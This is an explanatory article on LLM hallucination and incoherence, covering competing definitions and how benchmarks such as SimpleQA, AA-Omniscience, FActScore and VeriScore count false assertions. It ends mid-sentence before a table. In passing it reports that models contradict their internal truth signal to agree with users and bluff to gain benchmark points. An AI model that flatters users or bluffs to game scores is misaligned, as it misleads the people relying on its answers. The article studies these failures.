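# Incoherent output and hallucination in language models, and how false assertions are measured

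## What do "incoherent", "hallucination" and "false assertion" mean?

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Their output can be incoherent, meaning that it repeats itself, stops too early, jumps between subjects or contradicts itself. It can also be fluent but false. Researchers usually call fluent falsehoods hallucinations, but several of their definitions also include incoherent text, which makes it harder to tell whether the two problems tend to occur together.

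Fluency is how well formed and natural the sentences are, whatever their content. Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit each other and the question, whether or not they are true. A false assertion is a sentence that presents something untrue as fact. If someone asks which river flows through Madrid, the reply "The Danube flows through Madrid" is fluent and coherent, but it is also a false assertion.

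### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Nothing in this process checks whether the text is true, although a chatbot with a search tool can add documents to the model's input beforehand.

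The sampling temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At temperature 1, the software draws them in those proportions. At any other temperature T above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperature 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the unlikely tokens come up more often. Temperature 0.5 changes them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) links high temperatures to a greater risk of hallucination, because the software picks rare tokens more often. It also notes that very probable sequences often make surprisingly poor text, which is why developers use some randomness.

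### Four kinds of incoherence

Degenerate text is output that loops, nearly repeats itself or turns into gibberish, such as "The capital of Peru is the capital of the capital of the capital of the". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji, Lee and colleagues, traces the term "degeneration" to early work on models that favoured the most probable text. Machine translation researchers may call looping output a hallucination. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), for example, classes inadequate translations with erroneous repetitions as "oscillatory hallucinations".

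Fragments and jumps are milder forms of incoherence, as in "Lima became the capital in. Llamas live in herds. Therefore the coast." Parts of this are readable, and the sentence about llamas is true, but the parts do not connect. Grammatical prose can have the same fault. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) recall asking a model for solutions to a statistics test. In one case, it produced a loop of reasoning that never advanced towards a conclusion.

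An answer contradicts itself if it says "Lima is the capital of Peru" and then "Visitors to the capital, Cusco, should bring a coat." *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) gives an arithmetic example in which Nick has 10 apples, sells 4, eats half of the rest and buys 2 more. Using only well-formed sentences, the model correctly works out that 3 apples remain after Nick eats, then writes that he has 6, and ends with 8 instead of 5.

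Disagreement between answers to the same question shows up only when somebody asks more than once. If a model dates the founding of a club to 1920, then to 1934, then to 1951, each reply may be perfectly coherent by itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this with what they call error-incoherence. They take many answers to a question, usually at least 30, and split the model's error into a part due to bias, meaning a steady lean towards a wrong answer, and a part due to variance, meaning scatter:

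error = bias² + variance  
error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose two models answer a question with four options, of which A is right. One model picks B every time, and the other picks B, C and D equally often. In the version of the measure that uses squared distances, each wrong pick has an error of 2, so both models have an average error of 2. The first model has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's error is 1.33 from bias and 0.67 from variance, so its error-incoherence is about 0.33. The scores differ even though both models are always wrong, because error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not how often a model is wrong.

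Labels in the literature do not always match these four kinds. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) reported self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences produced by the 2023 version of ChatGPT. They found these by prompting the model a second time at the same point in its text and comparing the two sentences. The two sentences never appeared together in a finished answer, so the figure measures disagreement between answers, although the paper calls it self-contradiction.

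### What counts as a hallucination

Ji and colleagues define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and most later work starts from this definition. It comes from tasks such as summarising and translating, in which the model works from a supplied text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts that text, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and its summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the text neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, the summary of an article about a future COVID-19 vaccine mentions that China has already started clinical trials, but the article doesn't mention them.

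The sentence about China may well be true, which is why Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the supplied source) from factuality (agreement with the world). A text can have one without the other. For example, an exact summary of a mistaken article is faithful but not factual.

Huang and colleagues revised the categories of hallucination to suit chatbots, which often answer without a source. Factuality hallucination covers contradictions of known facts (Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone) and fabrications that nobody can verify (building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger"). Faithfulness hallucination covers departures from the user's instruction, the supplied context, or the model's own reasoning. In their example of the last type, a model reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Their scheme therefore counts self-contradiction,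 a kind of incoherence, as a kind of hallucination.

Others object to calling output a hallucination just because it is factually wrong. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say a model hallucinates only when its output conflicts with its input or its training data. In their example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. They consider this answer factually wrong but not a hallucination. They also redefine "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, so the word now has two technical senses. The distinction helps developers decide what to repair, but a reader who believes the answer has accepted a false assertion either way.

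In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to settle the disagreement by asking every study to state the reference it uses to judge whether a claim is true. For example, suppose a supplied passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is correct about the real world but counts as a hallucination if the passage is the reference. To apply their general rule, an evaluator breaks the output into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own. The output is a hallucination if and only if at least one of those claims is false according to the chosen reference. Claims whose truth is unknown do not make it a hallucination.

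The choice of definition can decide the answer to a research question in advance. Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that is incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified in an expert's judgement. Ji and colleagues' definition includes "nonsensical" text. Under either definition, broken text already counts as hallucination, so a study will find the two together without checking any facts. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by reserving the word for plausible falsehoods. Brunello complains that the field still has no objective, measurable definition, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the related point that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. Questions about incoherence need the narrow sense, so from here on "hallucination" means a false or unsupported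 assertion that a model presents as fact, unless a study defines it otherwise.

### Confabulations, lies, guesses and confidence

Some writers prefer "confabulation", a medical word for when some patients fill gaps in their memory with invented memories, without meaning to deceive. Bang and colleagues use it in passing to describe a model's account of the book collection at Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore. There it means little more than making up details the model doesn't know.

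A false assertion is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and, usually, wants to deceive the listener. It is debatable whether language models have beliefs in this sense. The closest thing to evidence in Huang and colleagues' survey is a group of studies in which a model's internal activity carried a signal about whether a statement was true, but its output sometimes contradicted that signal, for instance to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. A reader can tell from the text alone that an assertion is false, but not that it is a lie.

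An admitted guess, such as "Perhaps in March, but I am not sure", presents very little as fact. Liu and colleagues insist on distinguishing "X is true" from "X is likely true", and would check the second only if it contained something testable, such as a probability of 70%. An abstention is a refusal to answer or a statement that the model does not know. A bluff is a guess worded as knowledge, as when a student with no idea of a date writes "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn".

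"Confident" can refer to assertive wording, which is roughly what Norman and colleagues mean by the absence of qualifying language, to a probability that the model states in its answer, or to the internal probability that the model assigns to the tokens it writes. Chatbot users normally don't see this internal probability. It applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim itself, so the probability of a single answer can be split between "Lima" and "the city of Lima". Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

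A model can state an answer without hedging even when it assigns that answer a low probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real birthday is in autumn. None of the replies included a hedge, but the variation between them suggests that the model did not assign most of the probability to any single date. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance.

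### Coherence against truth

Coherence and truth can vary separately. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is the wrong answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. This table has that example in one cell and variations on it in the others.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. | Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. |
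| Incoherent | 2023, the Nobel one. Water is wet. Literature: Fosse, he won it. | 2023, the Nobel one. Water is wet. Literature: Murakami, he won it. |

In each row, changing a name makes a true text false without changing its coherence. A reader who had never heard of either novelist could tell which texts are coherent by reading them, but would have to look up the facts to tell which are true.

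Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, points out that a false statement may be internally coherent. A text that contradicts itself, however, must contain at least one false statement. An object cannot be entirely red and not red at the same time and in the same respect, so a text that asserts both contains a falsehood whatever the object looks like. Lee's coherent counterpart is an object that is red on one side only. A contradiction can also involve more than one false statement. When Mündler and colleagues checked the contradictory pairs from ChatGPT, both sentences were false in 63.1% of them.

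Degenerate text such as "Nobel the of the Nobel the of the" is neither true nor false, because it makes no claim. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, such output cannot be a hallucination, since it contains no atomic claim that could be false. Kalai and colleagues likewise leave nonsensical strings out of their main analysis, noting that the best current models rarely produce them. A model that answered every question with gibberish would never make a false assertion, though a test may well count all its answers as wrong.

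Extremely incoherent output makes no assertions, so it contains no false ones. Mildly incoherent output still makes claims, and logic alone can't show whether they are true, except where they contradict each other. A common cause, such as a high temperature or a gap in the model's knowledge, might produce both disjointed sentences and false ones, or it might just as easily produce fluent inventions. Finding out requires experiments, and there are three questions to answer. Does incoherence short of gibberish raise the rate of false assertions? How do researchers measure that rate, when a "hallucination rate" is a share of all questions in one benchmark and a share of the questions the model attempted in another? Can judging fluency or coherence, which a reader can do on the spot, substitute for checking accuracy?

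## How are false assertions counted in short factual answers?

False assertions are easiest to count when every question has one short answer that somebody has looked up in advance. In a closed-question test, a model answers hundreds or thousands of such questions from memory, a grader compares each reply with the reference answer, and the researchers add up the grades. Most confusion about hallucination rates arises because people divide the same number of wrong answers by different totals.

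### From question to grade

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and it soon became a standard test. It has 4,326 questions on subjects ranging from history and geography to television. According to Bang and colleagues, each question had to be answerable as of 2023, be difficult for leading models, and have a single answer that was backed by evidence and would not change over time. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, reports that GPT-4o and Claude both got less than half of the questions right.

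Suppose a question asks who was president of the United States in 1995. It specifies the year so that the answer won't change, and the question's author records "Bill Clinton" as the reference answer. The model sees only the question. A grader, which in SimpleQA is a version of ChatGPT with marking instructions, then compares the model's reply with the reference answer and gives one of three grades. It should mark "Clinton" as correct, "George Bush" as incorrect and "I'm not sure" as not attempted. An incorrect answer counts as a false assertion, and an unattempted question counts as an abstention.

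If the reference answer is wrong, the grader will mark true replies as false. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset has such faults, caused for example by ambiguous questions or websites with conflicting answers. These faults hardly matter when models fail half the test, but they can change the order of two models with similar scores. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) criticises the original for incorrect reference answers and an unbalanced mix of questions. It replaces the dataset with 1,000 filtered and corrected questions and improves the grader's prompt. Models take the new test without tools such as web search.

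*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test, FACTS Parametric, with questions on subjects that interest many users. Wikipedia supports every answer, so the facts were probably in a model's training data, and a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall them. The developers kept only questions that were still difficult for models.

Both tests select for difficult questions, so a model that gets 75% of SimpleQA wrong does not get 75% of everyday questions wrong. The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a chatbot misleads its users. The SimpleQA paper also leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers will improve on long ones, which researchers have to check claim by claim.

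### Questions that have no true answer

Some test questions are about things that do not exist, such as the opening hours of a bookstore called Storyhouse. Others contain a false premise, such as "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" She won two, so any year is a wrong answer. A good reply is that she won only two, or that the model has no information about a third.

When a question asks about an invented thing, the grader needs no reference answer and only has to decide whether the reply treats the thing as real. If a model supplies details for 30 out of 200 such questions, its fabrication rate is 15%. Researchers can run the same test with a supplied document by asking about things the document never mentions.

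Questions that have no answer, such as the opening hours of a shop that does not exist, remove the effect of lucky guesses. On an ordinary closed question, a model that guesses between two plausible dates will be right about half the time, and the grader will count the correct guesses as knowledge. However, a model that declined every question would have a fabrication rate of 0%, so the rate means little without a score on questions that do have answers.

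### How the denominator changes the score

OpenAI's post about the work of Kalai and colleagues compares the SimpleQA results of two models. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card lists as its successor, the figures were 22%, 26% and 52%. They give five different scores:

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
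|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers, out of attempted questions | 75 ÷ 99 = 75.8% | 26 ÷ 48 = 54.2% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 75 ÷ 76 = 98.7% | 26 ÷ 78 = 33.3% |
| Correct minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

The older model has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but does far worse on every measure that takes wrong answers into account. The size of the gap depends on the denominator. Wrong answers as a share of all questions show how often a user will get a wrong answer over many questions. Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions show how likely an answer is to be wrong once the model has given one, and by that measure gpt-5-thinking-mini is still wrong more than half the time. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show how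 often a model makes a false statement when it does not have the right answer.

The choice of denominator can determine which of two models has the lower "hallucination rate". Suppose that, out of 100 questions, model P gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10, while model Q gets 10 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 70. Q has the lower rate as a share of all questions (20% against 30%) and of the questions not answered correctly (22% against 75%). But P has the lower rate as a share of the answers given (33% against 67%).

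### When guessing pays

If a wrong answer costs nothing, a model should always guess. A random guess at somebody's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, whereas an abstention never earns a point. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and scoring the reply as follows:

correct answer: 1 point  
abstention: 0 points  
wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

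To see why this works, let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. If it answers, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score only when this expression is greater than 0. Multiplying it by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. Expanding gives p − pt − t + pt > 0, and the pt terms cancel, leaving p > t.

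A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the model should give it under the 75% threshold, where the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. Under the 90% threshold it should abstain, because the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It could be near 0 for a pub quiz but would need to be high for a question about a drug dose.

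At a threshold of 75%, OpenAI's o4-mini scores −201 points per hundred questions and its gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −56. The two models tie when a wrong answer loses 2/49 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%. o4-mini, the older model, scores higher only when the penalty is smaller than that. The models gave these answers without knowing the penalty, and they might have abstained more or less often if the instructions had stated it.

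A model can follow the rule well only if it is well calibrated. Researchers measure how far it falls short with a calibration error. In a common version, they group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 50% of them right. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points.

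A model can have a low calibration error and still give many false answers. A model that was right 24% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 24% would have a calibration error of 0. It would be wrong on 76% of the questions, and its confidence would not help pick out the true answers.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the unsuitable ones. For example, it narrowed a vague question about a contract law case to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and discarded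 a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

The models receive no documents or tools. Their instructions ask for just the answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. The grader can also mark an answer as partially correct. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty is not attempted. Jackson and colleagues then calculate two main scores:

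index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions  
hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The index uses Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 50% threshold, except that partially correct answers score 0. The hallucination rate divides by the number of questions not answered correctly, the third denominator in the table above.

Some grading rules affect what counts as a hallucination. If a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but it might have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader should mark the question as not attempted, even though Ginet is the reference answer. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by hedging more, without learning anything. Conversely, "1.5" counts as incorrect when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0, although most people would call that answer incomplete rather than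 invented.

Only three of the first 36 models scored above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to accuracy. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, but Jackson and colleagues found that they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

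Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. That rate applies to the 84% of questions it did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the whole test, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. But Haiku also gave far fewer correct answers. Leaving partially correct answers aside, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku was much better at declining to answer, but the answers it did give were no more reliable. Jackson and colleagues suggest using models that decline in this way with search tools, since a model that recognises what it does not know can look it up.

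The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong and abstains on 25. Its rate is the 25 wrong answers divided by the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it had skipped, it still makes 25 false statements, but its rate becomes 25 ÷ 40 = 62.5%. The measure therefore puts the most knowledgeable models at a disadvantage.

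One weakness of the index is that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of one third. They also warn that the questions are all in English and that having GPT-5 write them might favour OpenAI's models.

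In October 2026, the company replaced the test with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Most models score lower because the company removed the 600 questions it had published and questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones.

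At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (formerly called the index) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

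Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also makes more than four times as many false statements. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

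### Where the percentages in the press come from

News articles that report hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience don't always explain the denominator. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, all from the first version of the test. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, then the highest accuracy of any model, and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%. Its wrong answers therefore came to about 37% of all questions, or about 39% of the questions it attempted, but a reader could easily conclude that 86% of its answers were false.

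The 22% figure for Grok 4.20 also comes from the first version. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* correctly describes it as how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, instead writes that the model hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions, which changes the denominator to all questions. A later release of Grok 4.20 had a rate of 17% in Artificial Analysis' standings that spring.

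Voss attributes the 4.2% in that article's title to Gemini 4 Carbon on version 1.1, as updated on 7 November 2026, but the company's standings from six days earlier list Carbon at 11% and Argon at 4%. Unless the update greatly changed Carbon's result, the article seems to have given Argon's rate to Carbon. It also mentions rates of 3.3% to 7% for summarising, which concern faithfulness and cannot be compared with rates for answers from memory. It names no test or denominator for its ranges of 15% to 52% and above 60%.

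The hallucination rate should be reported alongside accuracy. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' standings for the first version of *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. To reach 1%, a model must avoid giving a wrong answer on nearly every question it cannot get right. The rate doesn't measure how many questions it did get right. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index score, 44.

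### Do tests keep models guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that a model trained to reproduce the distribution of ordinary text will produce some errors, even if the text contains none. They also argue that hallucinations persist through later training because most tests award points for correct answers and none for abstaining, so developers end up with models that guess. Jackson and colleagues accept this second claim and designed their index in response to it.

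The scoring argument is sound, since guessing does raise accuracy, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. The developers of Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 faced the same public tests, yet the models' hallucination rates were 26% and 81%. The tests alone can't account for that difference, so the developers' own choices must matter a good deal. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was two points less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, which suggests that a company can accept a lower score to get fewer false answers.

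The claim also faces a commercial objection. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes an enormous market for a chatbot that doesn't make things up. If that is right, developers already have a much stronger reason to reduce hallucination than a place on a leaderboard, and their limited success suggests that the problem is technical as well as one of bad incentives. A defender of the claim could reply that customers choose models partly by their leaderboard scores, or that they dislike chatbots that keep saying "I don't know".

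AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers, but it has not settled whether such penalties reduce hallucination. Five months after it appeared, GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher on its index than GPT-5.4, but The Decoder attributed this mostly to better recall, with only modest gains on hallucination. That is weak evidence against Kalai and colleagues, because most other tests still rewarded guessing. Even the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, has mixed incentives. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of it, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions on which models must state their confidence but are scored only on whether they are right. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one loses points for wrong answers, and then compare how often each makes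 false statements and how many correct answers the penalized copy gives up.

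## How are false claims counted in long answers?

A short answer can be graded as right, wrong or missing, but a page of text may contain forty claims of which thirty are true. A single grade would hide this mix, so researchers split the answer into atomic claims, check each one and report the share that passes. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT. About 40% of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not.

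Most current methods are based on two earlier ones. Min and colleagues built FActScore to check biographies against Wikipedia. Then in 2024, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues, introduced LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a program that checks the answers with Google.

### Splitting the answer

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Roald Amundsen was born in Norway in 1872. He was the bravest explorer of his age. In 1911 he led the first expedition to reach the South Pole, having sailed south on the Endurance." A language model instructed to split the answer into separate claims gets two from the first sentence, one about his birthplace and one about his birth year. It gets three from the last sentence: that he led the first expedition to reach the Pole, that this happened in 1911, and that he sailed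 on the Endurance.

Each claim must make sense by itself, because it is checked without the rest of the answer. If an answer about Amundsen says "He sailed south on the Endurance", the software has to replace "he" with Amundsen's name, because the sentence is true of Ernest Shackleton. FActScore skips this step. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that it produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing whose credits they are. SAFE rewrites such claims in a separate step. VeriScore, the method Song and colleagues developed, gives the splitting model up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so that the model can fill in the names as it extracts the claims.

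The remark about the bravest explorer is an opinion, and the software should drop it. FActScore and SAFE start by extracting everything, including statements like "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number", which are Song and colleagues' examples. SAFE then filters the claims for relevance, but the filter also removes some that are worth checking. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a method that treats examples and hypotheticals as factual claims may penalize a model unfairly. VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state, along with the details needed to identify it. In answers by GPT-4, it found about 3 such claims per hundred sentences of fiction and 231 per hundred sentences of non-fiction.

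A later paper, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), has the model first pick out the checkable part of a sentence, then replace the pronouns, identify the relationships and finally write the claims. In one example, it discards a remark that little else is known about a woman's whereabouts.

There is no obvious right size for a claim. From a text about Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. These claims overlap, so the same information counts several times. Splitting can also lose information. Song and colleagues give the example of the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without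 confirming that the victory contributed to the reputation.

### Finding evidence and labelling the claims

The Amundsen answer has five checkable claims. In the automated version of FActScore, software retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a language model judges each claim against them. In SAFE, a model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds it decides whether the results support the claim. VeriScore uses the claim itself as its only query and reads up to ten results. All three should support four of the claims and reject the one about the ship, since Amundsen sailed on the Fram. The usual score is precision:

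precision = supported ÷ (supported + unsupported)

Here it is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

VeriScore labels a claim unsupported if search results contradict it or leave it undecided, so an unsupported claim may be true. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left the other 42% undecided. A precision of 55% therefore does not mean that 45% of the claims are false. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The researchers searched extensively and found nothing for or against it.

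Min and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by asking only whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether it is true. They assume that the source does not contradict itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a fact. Biographies suit these assumptions fairly well, but the annotators still rejected a film credit for the actress Julia Faye because neither her page nor the film's mentioned it.

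In answers about 183 people, InstructGPT had a precision of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. These systems are long out of date, but the results show how much precision depends on the choice of subject. Annotators marked some facts as irrelevant because they had nothing to do with the person or depended on an earlier mistake. The score counts these facts as failures, and leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's precision to about 85%.

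Researchers automated checking because human checking cost $4 per biography, but automatic checking can also be expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers with OpenAI's models, then trained smaller open models to do the same work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds a faster metric based on theirs.

### Precision, recall and length

A model can raise its precision by saying less. FActScore leaves out questions that the model declines to answer, and a one-line biography with one correct fact gets 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that accurately describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she became queen. They recommend reporting precision together with the abstention rate and the average number of facts.

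SAFE instead combines precision with a measure of whether the answer contains enough correct information. The evaluator chooses a number K of supported claims that an answer should contain, and calculates:

recall at K = min(supported ÷ K, 1)  
F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Once an answer has K supported claims, its recall is 1, and further supported claims can't raise it.

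Suppose answer A has 9 supported claims and 1 unsupported claim, and answer B has 24 supported and 16 unsupported. Their precision is 90% and 60%. Song and colleagues used a K of 11 for questions from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and 32 for LongFact, which would give these scores:

| | K = 11 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of A | 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 | 9 ÷ 32 = 0.28 |
| Recall of B | 1 | 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75 |
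| F1 of A | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| F1 of B | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The two answers tie at K = 14. At higher values of K, B scores higher, even though it contains 16 unsupported claims and A contains only one. F1 at K is a reasonable measure of how useful an answer is, but precision is a better measure of how often a model says false things.

One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and had an average VeriScore of 56.0. Another wrote about 9 and scored 43.5, which Song and colleagues attribute to its lower recall. They set K to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers to a set of questions, so adding a few models that write long answers could change every model's score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of supported claims, and it uses GPT-5 to check the claims. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones,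 although both are called VeriScore.

All these formulas give every claim the same weight, so naming the wrong ship counts as much as giving the wrong dose of a drug. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, also weights claims equally. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, weights claims by risk.

### HalluHard

LongFact has become too easy for the best models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family, even without web search, and note that such tests tend to use topics that the web covers thoroughly. Their own benchmark, HalluHard, uses more specialized material and requires models to cite their sources.

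The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question asks whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, a mechanic said he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

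For each claim, an automatic judge checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The judge can search the web up to five times and open whole pages and PDF files, whereas SAFE uses only the short extracts in search results. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist (a reference failure) or if it exists but doesn't support the claim (a content failure). As an example of a content failure, Fan and colleagues describe a claim that cites the SimpleQA paper as evidence that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, which it doesn't.

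The coding questions work differently, because a function that looks invented may have its definition elsewhere in the same reply. The judge therefore reads the whole reply and looks for nonexistent packages, functions and installation commands. One mistake makes the entire reply a hallucination. The rates, in percent, include these:

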